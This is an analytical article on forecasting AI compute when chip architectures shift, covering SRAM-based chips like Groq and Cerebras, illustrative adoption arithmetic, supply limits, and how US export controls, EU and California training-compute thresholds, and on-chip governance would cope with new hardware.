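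The usual units also work badly for unusual chips. Forecasters track HBM bandwidth, but Groq's latest chip has no HBM and reads its own SRAM at 150 trillion bytes per second, about 19 times the bandwidth of a B200. Shafiq and Biewer also think the operations of FuriosaAI's chip are not comparable with a GPU's, because it combines grids of numbers with more than two dimensions in one step. That example is weaker, because the step still consists of multiplications and additions that forecasters can count.

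They also expect AI to shorten chip design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that moving a library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. If whole chips took weeks to design instead of a year or more, a newcomer would no longer lose its lead during design, though it would still wait months for the factory to make the chips.

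Shafiq and Biewer would keep a profile of each type of chip, listing what limits its design, its manufacture and its use in data centres. They would then model how fast the chip could spread if engineers removed a limit. Cerebras depends on how many wafer-sized processors its manufacturer can produce, Groq on the density and cost of SRAM, and GPUs mainly on how much of their speed software can use. The method is at an early stage. Shafiq and Biewer concede in a footnote that they expect GPUs to remain dominant until 2028, so extrapolating the trend may cause little error before then.

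Max Hawkins of Georgia Tech replied in the comments that forecasters need one better unit rather than many models. Hawkins would measure how much uncertainty about the result each operation removes, in bits, so multiplying by a number known to be zero would count as zero. This would put noisy, analogue and low-precision chips on one scale. But a chip's data-sheet figure would still be a maximum that doesn't account for memory, the main weakness of the current units. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index addresses that weakness more directly.

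### The case for one trend

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* fits a single trend of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 to chips from several companies. Buyers replaced most of their hardware in that time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the A100 and its version for China made up 58% of the capacity Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2022 and under 2% a year later. But nearly all the chips in this trend multiply matrices and use HBM, so the trend is evidence about new generations and new suppliers, not about a new kind of chip. The last change to a new kind of chip, from ordinary processors to GPUs after 2012, distorted the trend that OpenAI published in 2018.

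Large buyers also commit years ahead. CRN reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom's agreement with Google covers future TPU generations, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Such contracts leave less money for a new kind of chip, but they have also moved a lot of spending away from Nvidia.

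Limited factory capacity also slows a change of hardware, but only for some designs. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. A newcomer that needs HBM has to compete with them for memory that is almost sold out. A chip that keeps its data in SRAM needs wafers but no HBM, so its maker could expand by outbidding phone makers. *The inference chip architecture map*, by damnang2, reports that the start-ups d-Matrix and Tenstorrent avoid HBM by using cheaper kinds of memory. Tenstorrent's chief executive, Jim Keller, has said that nobody can beat Nvidia while using HBM.

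Nvidia's habit of adopting rival ideas is better evidence for a steady trend in its sales than for one in its chips. It licensed Groq's design in December 2025 and had a rack of the new version in full production by late August 2026. Nvidia reports a speed of 3,400 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model with 100,000 tokens of text, four times that of the nearest competitor. It also sells links that connect customers' own chips to its racks.

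According to weijinresearch's *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can't Yet Solve*, Nvidia's chief executive suggested that LPUs, the Groq-type chips, make up about 25% of a mixed installation. Each LPU has about 1/25 of the arithmetic speed of a Rubin GPU. If one rack in four held 256 LPUs and the others held 72 Rubin GPUs each, the LPUs would supply under 5% of the arithmetic. Buyers could therefore install many LPUs with little effect on the count of H100-equivalents.

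### How much a cheaper chip would add

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. A company spends 30% of its computing budget on generating text, and a new chip does that work at a tenth of the cost. The company can now do all its old work with 73% of the budget: 70% for everything else and 3% for text. Each dollar buys 1/0.73 = 1.37 times as much work. If a chip takes over a share s of spending and does the work k times more cheaply:

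gain = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

The AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 1.37-fold gain takes ln(1.37) / ln(2.5) = 0.34 years, or about four months. A chip that took over all the work at a tenth of the cost would equal about two and a half years of growth. The table gives other cases, in months of growth.

| Share of spending taken over | 2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |
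|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 4.7 | 10 | 12 |
| 100% | 9 | 30 | 60 |

Unless the chip takes over most of the work, its price matters less than the share of the work it does. Even a free chip that did 30% of the work would add less than five months of progress.

The operator also pays for power and buildings. If chips account for 60% of the cost of generating text, making them ten times cheaper cuts that cost by 54%, and the gain shrinks to about two months. A given gain is worth more months if the trend slows. Epoch AI sees some evidence of slowing since 2024, though it is not statistically significant. At 1.5-fold growth a year, a gain of 1.37 times would be worth nine months.

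The average also obscures the fact that all of the gain is in generating text. If the company kept spending 30% of its budget on generating text, it would generate ten times as much text and train no more models than before. A forecast of how many AI agents can run should therefore include a much larger allowance for new chips than a forecast of training compute.

### How fast a rival could take over

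As a second example, suppose a rival design starts with 1% of the capacity shipped in a year and the incumbent with 99%, and the ratio of the rival's share to the incumbent's grows 2.4-fold a year. The rival draws level after ln(99) / ln(2.4) = 5.2 years. This calculation resembles the catch-up formula, with market shares in place of chip speeds.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
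| Rival's share of shipments | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 45% | 66% |

The rival hardly affects the total for three years, then quickly takes over. If the whole market grows 2.5-fold a year, the rival has to grow five- to sixfold in each of the first four years. The market as a whole grew that fast only in 2023.

This S-shaped path comes from a model by Fisher and Pry, in which new products gradually replace old ones. One weakness of the model, according to *Technological Parasitism* (2019), is that it only covers competition, while technologies also interact in other ways. For example, Nvidia plans to run Rubin GPUs and LPUs on the same AI model, so each LPU sold for this purpose also needs GPUs.

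The TPU has gained on Nvidia much more slowly than the illustration assumes. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google received 19% as much new capacity as Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023. Two years later the ratio was 33%, based on the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* of 976,000 H100-equivalents for Google and 2.96 million for Nvidia. The ratio grew about 1.3-fold a year, and at that pace a design that started at 1% would need 16 years to match Nvidia.

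Replacement can also be far quicker. The ratio of H100s to A100s in Nvidia's shipments, measured by capacity and including the versions for China, rose about 80-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023. Nvidia sold both chips, and CUDA programs ran on both. Epoch AI found that new number formats, which needed more adaptation, took three to four years to spread widely. A new kind of chip would probably spread fastest if Nvidia sold it, so Nvidia's purchase of the Groq licence may have made a change of architecture more likely.

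### Scenarios and ranges

A forecaster can allow for modest surprises by widening the range with distance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by an average amount each year plus a random shock. Over longer periods the shocks add up. The forecaster has also estimated the average from a limited number of past years, and that error grows in proportion to the distance. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes with shocks of typical size K:

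variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The same formula can apply to computing capacity. The table assumes average growth of 2.5-fold a year, four past years of data, and K = 0.3, so a typical year's growth differs from the average by a factor of 1.35. About two-thirds of outcomes would fall inside each range.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range | Error factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
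| 1 | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 16-fold | 8 to 31 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 98-fold | 36 to 267 | 2.7 |

These ranges are probably too narrow, because growth fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards, which is a larger shock than K = 0.3 would usually produce. They still easily cover a specialist chip that adds 37%, but not a tenfold gain from a complete takeover.

A different trend formula would not solve this. Forecasters often choose between Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily with time, and Wright's law, in which it falls with total production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both on past data for many technologies and found that they mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

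Large changes need separate scenarios, each with its own probability. The weights below are invented to show the arithmetic for a forecast three years ahead. Each multiplier applies to the capacity expected from the trend.

| Scenario | Probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving as they do now | 75% | 1.0 |
| A chip ten times cheaper takes over 30% of spending | 15% | 1.37 |
| Buyers spend 30% of their money on a design that fails or arrives late | 7% | 0.7 |
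| A chip ten times cheaper takes over everything | 3% | 10 |

The average multiplier is 1.30, but moving the last scenario's 3% probability to the first row would lower it to 1.03 without changing the most likely outcome. A forecaster who publishes only the average hides how much it depends on a guess about one unlikely event, so the whole table is more useful to readers.

History gives only a rough guide to that probability because it offers a single case. Researchers had combined convolutional networks with the standard training method by 1989, and since then AI has had one complete change of hardware, to GPUs. One event in 37 years suggests a chance of about 8% in any three years. A switch would be harder now than in 2012, when researchers could change hardware by buying two gaming cards, so a lower figure seems reasonable.

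### Wafers, memory and power

Some limits on AI compute change slowly whichever chip succeeds, so a forecaster can estimate them separately. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how to do this for wafers. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so the worldwide total is about 445,000. The price could be between $17,000 and $22,000, which puts TSMC's output at 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. To account for such uncertainty, Epoch AI draws each unknown number at random from its range, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median with a 90% range.

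Packaging capacity provides a check on the 2.5-fold trend. Industry estimates put TSMC's advanced packaging capacity at about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 70,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity grows evenly between those dates, its 2026 average is 1.6 times its 2025 average, close to the 1.65-fold growth in chip production that Dean assumed. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold, each packaged wafer would have to provide about 1.6 times as much of it as in 2025. Dean expected a yearly improvement of only 1.35-fold, so either chips are improving faster than that or growth in computing power has to slow.

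Memory is currently the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the HBM shortage will last through 2027 and that the supply of advanced wafers will become a more serious limit over the next few years. HBM's share of AI chip component costs also rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. But Groq's and Cerebras's processors use no HBM, so its supply doesn't limit how many can be made. A forecast based on HBM alone would therefore miss the kind of chip that has the most to gain from the shortage.

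Power and lithography machines limit every design. Europe 2031 assumes about 700 of the most advanced lithography machines by 2031, with half their output going to AI. That would be enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts of new AI hardware, slightly above the forecast's 373. To turn gigawatts into operations, a forecaster also has to assume how much work a chip does per watt, and a new design would change that figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so better chips supplied a factor of about 1.3 a year. Shafiq and Biewer note that chips which calculate inside or beside their memory could use far less power. A forecast that fixes work per watt would miss this gain.

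### Early signs of a switch

Large contracts give the earliest warning of a change in hardware, because buyers sign them years before delivery. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating Cerebras and Groq systems for uses that need very quick replies, such as spoken conversation. Shafiq and Biewer cite reports from May 2026 that Anthropic was discussing a purchase from Fractile, a start-up that puts SRAM and arithmetic on the same piece of silicon. These deals are still small or unsigned, while buyers have contracted for tens of gigawatts of GPUs and custom chips with HBM. A contract for several gigawatts of a design without HBM would be a stronger sign of change.

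Component purchases give about two to four months' notice of a change in hardware. If AI companies' use of advanced wafers grew much faster than their use of HBM, that would suggest a move to chips with large SRAM. Looking at wafer use alone would be misleading, because Nvidia's Rubin GPUs also need more 3-nanometre wafers. The ratio of a rival's shipments to Nvidia's comes later but is easier to interpret. Forecasters should wait until it has risen for several quarters before relying on it, since it can also rise temporarily when Nvidia's sales dip between generations.

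Developers disclose little about which chips train the leading models, although this information would be valuable. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Companies sometimes mix hardware while switching from one chip to another. Amazon, for example, trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia chips.

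Mentions in research papers are a poor early sign of a change of hardware. Air Street Press counts 264 mentions of Groq, up 49%. That is the most for any start-up's chip, but only about 0.5% of the total. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which began shipping in late 2024, have 902 mentions, under 2% of the total. The A100, which Nvidia has almost stopped selling, has 15,327.

### Would a new kind of AI still run on GPUs?

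A GPU can run almost any program, so what matters in practice is how much of its speed a new algorithm could use. Algorithms that do little arithmetic per byte read from memory, or whose threads take different branches, would leave most of the chip idle.

Hooker's hardware lottery implies that researchers are unlikely to develop such algorithms far. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the idea to the Transformer, which fitted GPUs unusually well. That fit attracted better tools, larger models and more money, and the Transformer's popularity can now look like proof that it was the best idea. The same process should also favour successors that suit GPUs.

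*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes SEAD, a network in which each part updates itself from its neighbours. The paper suggests it could suit future chips whose parts work locally and without a common clock. But SEAD is trained on each step separately, so on a GPU it behaves like an ordinary convolutional network. If the data contained only the start and end of a process, training might have to run through every step in between, which would take more computation.

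A new algorithm could also reduce the need for hardware. Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that models still do far more work than each answer requires, and that a software improvement can reach data centres within days. The estimated saving runs from 140,000-fold to 5.5 billion-fold and rests partly on a comparison with the number of books in a library. A range that wide is a guess, and cheaper answers would probably lead people to ask for more of them. But Trask is right about the speed of software improvements, so a forecaster should keep results per operation separate from operations per dollar. Results per operation can change within days on chips that companies already own.

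The harder case for forecasters is an algorithm that works much better than the Transformer but runs at 10% of a GPU's peak performance, compared with the Transformer's 40%. When running it, the world's GPUs would do a quarter of the useful computation implied by their H100-equivalents. A chip built for the algorithm that reached 40% of a similar peak at the same price would start with four times the GPU's performance per dollar. If GPUs kept improving by 32% a year on that measure, they would take five years to catch up, which is long enough to design and sell a new chip. But Nvidia could redesign its GPUs for the algorithm, as it did for neural networks after the first TPU.

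## Chip rules and compute thresholds when the hardware changes

A forecaster can allow for a new kind of chip by adding a scenario, but a regulator usually has to set one threshold in advance, which stays in force until someone amends the rule.

In 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained why governments that want to regulate AI often turn to computing power. Large clusters of chips are easy to find because they fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Officials can count chips and operations. Few companies can make the hardware. Epoch AI notes that TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

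These advantages apply to almost any AI chip, but some of the rules built on them would survive a change of hardware better than others. US export controls depend heavily on architecture because they limit the speed of individual chips. Laws that apply above a set number of training operations depend on it much less. Controls built into chips would work only if every important maker included them, while controls on factories and their machines cover most designs.

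### How the United States replaced an earlier measure

The United States has already had to replace one measure of computer speed because architectures changed. For more than a decade, its export controls used composite theoretical performance (CTP), a formula that added up a machine's theoretical operations per second. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains why CTP stopped working. Cheap PC processors had gained multimedia instructions, which do arithmetic on short numbers. CTP counted these operations and overstated the processors' speed on scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also hardly distinguished clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which work on long lists of numbers and mattered more for military research.

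The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit operations. It multiplied the peak speed of vector processors by 0.9 and that of non-vector processors by 0.3, to roughly account for the share of peak speed that each type reached on real programs. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 trillion and a cluster of non-vector processors at 2.5 trillion.

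Experts had suggested alternatives since 1999, and US agencies ran tests in 2004, but the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, did not agree on the replacement formula until December 2005. Some proposals included memory bandwidth or the links between processors, but the agencies rejected them because these quantities were hard to define or required more private data from manufacturers.

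The Wassenaar countries set one of the new limits, the level for computer software and technology, at 0.04 trillion, based on the chips that manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007. The bureau's example was a dual-core Itanium running at 4 gigahertz, but the fastest Itanium ever sold ran at about 2.7 gigahertz.

The formula also gave no weight to the hardware that later mattered for AI. Nvidia's GeForce 8800, released later that year, could not do 64-bit arithmetic, so its hundreds of billions of 32-bit operations per second counted as zero. The 2006 rule excluded operations on shorter numbers because they inflated the figures for scientific computing, but by 2022 those operations were the main thing a rule about AI chips had to measure.

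### US limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It used the measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8).

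A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data quickly with other chips. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the link limit as 600 billion bytes per second, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links that ran at exactly that speed.

Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but the same 16-bit speed as the A100 and H100. Slower links make large training runs less efficient but still possible. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on H800s.

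A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link limit, partly to simplify the calculation. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The bureau also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 could need a licence if their density was high enough.

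The density limit stops a company from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia made a chip with a quarter of the H100's arithmetic units on a quarter of its 814 square millimetres. Its TPP would be about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would match the H100's at about 19, well above the 5.92 at which the strictest controls began.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was large but had a low processing speed. Its TPP was about 2,370 and its density 2.9, just under the limits that applied to it. But Nvidia kept the memory fast, so an H20 can still generate text for a single user faster than an H100. In April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to the H20, then partly loosened the controls later that year. In both rounds, Nvidia had designed a chip that did well on something the rule did not measure.

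### What the 2026 limits do

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the rules in January 2026. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 billion bytes per second. DRAM is the type of memory chip used in HBM and in ordinary computer memory. Exporters still need a licence to send these chips to China, but officials now decide each application case by case instead of normally refusing it.

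The rule also requires the chips to be already on sale in the United States and the exporter to show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Whatever the chip's architecture, exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, so a start-up that has sold 1,000 chips at home could export at most 500.

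The table applies the two limits to several chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the TPP of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the other TPP figures are calculated from the chips' peak speeds. The last column shows how many chips add up to 12 million TPP, the limit in a newer rule on rented computing.

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth to DRAM (billion bytes/s) | Application to export to China | Chips in 12 million TPP |
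|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Case by case | 577 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Normally refused | 333 |
| Google Ironwood | 36,900 | 7,370 | Normally refused | 325 |
| Groq LPU, first version | 6,000 | 0 | Case by case | 2,000 |

Groq advertised up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its first LPU. That gives a TPP of 6,000, enough to need a licence under the 2023 limits but far below 21,000. The chip has no DRAM, so its DRAM bandwidth is zero. Its arithmetic units read the on-chip SRAM at 80 trillion bytes per second, about 12 times the new bandwidth limit, but that limit applies only to data moving between the processor and DRAM chips. It therefore does not restrict processors that keep a model in SRAM.

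A chip with Groq's memory and about a fifth of its arithmetic speed would fall outside the 2023 limits, yet it could serve a single user about as quickly as Groq's chip does. Generating text for one user takes two operations per parameter. Groq's memory can supply 80 trillion 8-bit parameters per second, so the chip can use only 160 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of 1,280. The lowest TPP in the 2023 limits is 1,600.

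Such a chip would be poor at training and could serve few users at once, so it would mainly suit customers who pay for very fast replies. TPP remains a reasonable measure for training.

Cerebras also keeps its data in SRAM, but its wafer-sized processor exceeds the TPP limit. Cerebras advertises a peak of 125,000 trillion operations per second. Even if only a tenth of that counted, the TPP would be 200,000 at 16 bits. The rule treats Groq and Cerebras so differently, despite their similar memory designs, mainly because Cerebras doesn't cut the wafer into separate chips.

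Counting on-chip bandwidth as well would not be a simple fix, because every processor, even the one in a phone, has caches and registers that it can read very quickly. A workable limit would have to combine the memory's speed and size, and regulators would face the same problem of definition that deterred them in 2006.

Some rules fit particular products so closely that a new design would rarely fall under them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a 25% US tariff from January 2026 applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second. The H200 falls within both ranges, but the H100 is not covered because its memory is slower, even though it has the same TPP.

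### Country limits and rented computing

The government has also tried to limit the total computing power a country or company can use. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, capped many countries' purchases in total TPP, and controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it, according to a decision by the US Congress's audit office (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

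The formal withdrawal took another 18 months. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 removed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model parameters. The new rule kept the worldwide reach of the controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

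The November rule also covers rented computing, which earlier controls left out. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent access abroad to chips it could not buy.

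Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that work as one system count together, so splitting the chips between them doesn't avoid the limit. A cluster of 758 H100s, the most that fits under the limit, would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% of its peak speed.

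A limit on total TPP can be strict or lenient for unusual chips such as Groq's, depending on whether the customer needs many copies of a model or very fast answers. The 333 B200s that fit under the limit could hold at least 333 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. The 2,000 first-generation Groq LPUs that fit would hold only six, but together they could read their memory 60 times as fast as the B200s.

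### Thresholds on training operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A developer running H100s for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need about 3,200 of them to cross the European threshold and 32,000 to cross the Californian one.

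Neither law mentions the type of chip. Training a given model with a given method takes about the same number of multiplications on a GPU, a TPU or a Cerebras wafer. The thresholds also count the operations a chip performs, not its peak speed, so if a chip runs at 10% of peak, its idle units don't add to the total.

The count still depends on what qualifies as an operation. Suppose a training run takes 6 × 10²⁴ steps, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Chip makers usually count each step as two operations, which gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the European threshold. If the chip does both parts in one instruction and the developer counts that as one operation, the total is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. A chip that skips multiplications by zero could also bring the total below the threshold, if half of the numbers were zeros and skipped steps did not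 count.

The two laws also differ in which operations they count. California's counts integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. The Act defines a floating-point number broadly, as an integer scaled by an exponent, so Nervana's Flexpoint format, in which a block of integers shared one exponent, would probably qualify. The Act might not count training done with plain integers, and it is unclear how either law would count arithmetic done with light or analogue currents. No leading developer is known to train models in these ways, so these gaps are still theoretical.

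Neither law's compute threshold adjusts for the number of bits used in each operation, although TPP does. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can do twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time.

New hardware also makes total training compute harder to check. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate operations from the model's design, or from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, training time, peak speed and average utilisation. Officials have a good idea of the utilisation to expect from an H100. For a new architecture that could plausibly run at 10% to 40% of peak, the hardware method gives a fourfold range of estimates.

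### Are thresholds only a first filter?

Sara Hooker, who proposed the idea of the hardware lottery, criticised compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, arguing that the relation between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older models that took far more compute to train. Techniques applied after training, such as giving a model tools or letting it reason for longer, can make it much more capable with little extra training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the distribution of new models, combined with other measures of risk.

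Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year, but only as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they start and measure it easily, and it is roughly related to capability. In their view, a threshold should identify which models deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need.

The two positions are closer than they look, and their disagreement depends largely on what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. The AI Act uses its threshold partly as a filter. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that figure and amend the threshold. California's law gives developers no similar way to argue that a model should be exempt, but it requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions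 every year, starting in 2027.

As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more developers. If performance per dollar improves by 32% a year, the cost of 10²⁶ operations falls to a quarter in five years. A chip that made training ten times cheaper would cut the cost by more than that at once. A regulator who wanted the threshold to cover only the few largest developers would have to raise it quickly, while one who was concerned about capability itself might leave it alone.

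Hooker's objection is stronger for inference chips. A chip that generates text at a tenth of the cost could let a company run ten times as many AI agents without any more training. A threshold on training compute, such as Heim and Koessler's filter, could still identify the underlying model but would not detect the tenfold growth in its use.

### Controls built into chips

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on chips that would physically limit the size of a training run. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with each other, but at no more than a billion bytes per second with anything outside the group. Each device would hold a secret key in tamper-resistant silicon and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the group. The bureau suggested exempting such products from the export limits.

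This could work because 256 H100s running at 40% of peak would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations and 31 years to perform 10²⁶. Joining several groups would help little, because chips that train one model together have to exchange updates regularly. For a model as large as GPT-3, at 16 bits per parameter, one update is 350 billion bytes and would take almost six minutes to send. If a run needed 100,000 exchanges, the transfers alone would take more than a year. Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken this protection.

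The example assumes chips like the H100. Running a 70-billion-parameter model takes 305 of Groq's first LPUs, so a group limited to 256 chips couldn't run it. But 256 of Cerebras's wafers, at a tenth of their advertised peak, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year. Limiting the group's total TPP instead of its number of chips would narrow this gap.

Checking a chip's location depends less on its design. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Any processor with a protected key could do this, whatever its memory or arithmetic units.

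These schemes need all the important makers to take part. US law can reach Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which together design most of the world's AI chips. But Huawei, which made about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, would have no reason to include an American control. The schemes would weaken further if new suppliers outside US jurisdiction gained market share.

A feature added to next year's chips would be missing from chips already in use, unless makers could add it through software. Epoch AI found that leading AI models were still being trained on a typical leading chip 3.9 years after its release. Without such an update, the feature would therefore take several years to cover most large training runs.

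### Factories, lithography and memory

Controls on manufacturing depend least on a chip's architecture. GPUs and custom chips such as TPUs go through the same main steps of design, fabrication and packaging, according to IAPS. A country that can't buy EUV machines has trouble making the most advanced processors of any kind. The United States and several allies restrict these machines, along with HBM and the advanced processor silicon inside AI chips.

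The US also places obligations on chip factories. A factory making an advanced chip for a designer not on an approved list must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless there is acceptable evidence that it isn't. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption. This approach suits unfamiliar designs better than a limit on chip speed, because a new architecture starts out restricted and the designer has to show that it should not be.

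Supply-chain controls are also harder to evade by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total AI computing power. Finished AI chips are small and valuable, whereas an EUV machine weighs 165 tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. But controls on machines act slowly, because they limit the chips a country can make in future years and don't affect those it already has.

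A change of architecture could weaken chip export rules. Groq and Cerebras use no HBM, so a ban on exporting it would not affect their designs. Groq's first LPU was made on a 14-nanometre process, which doesn't need EUV machines, so a country with older factories could build a similar chip, though it would need much more silicon. The 305 LPUs that hold a 70-billion-parameter model, at about 725 square millimetres each, have roughly 270 times the processor area of the single H100 that can hold the same model.
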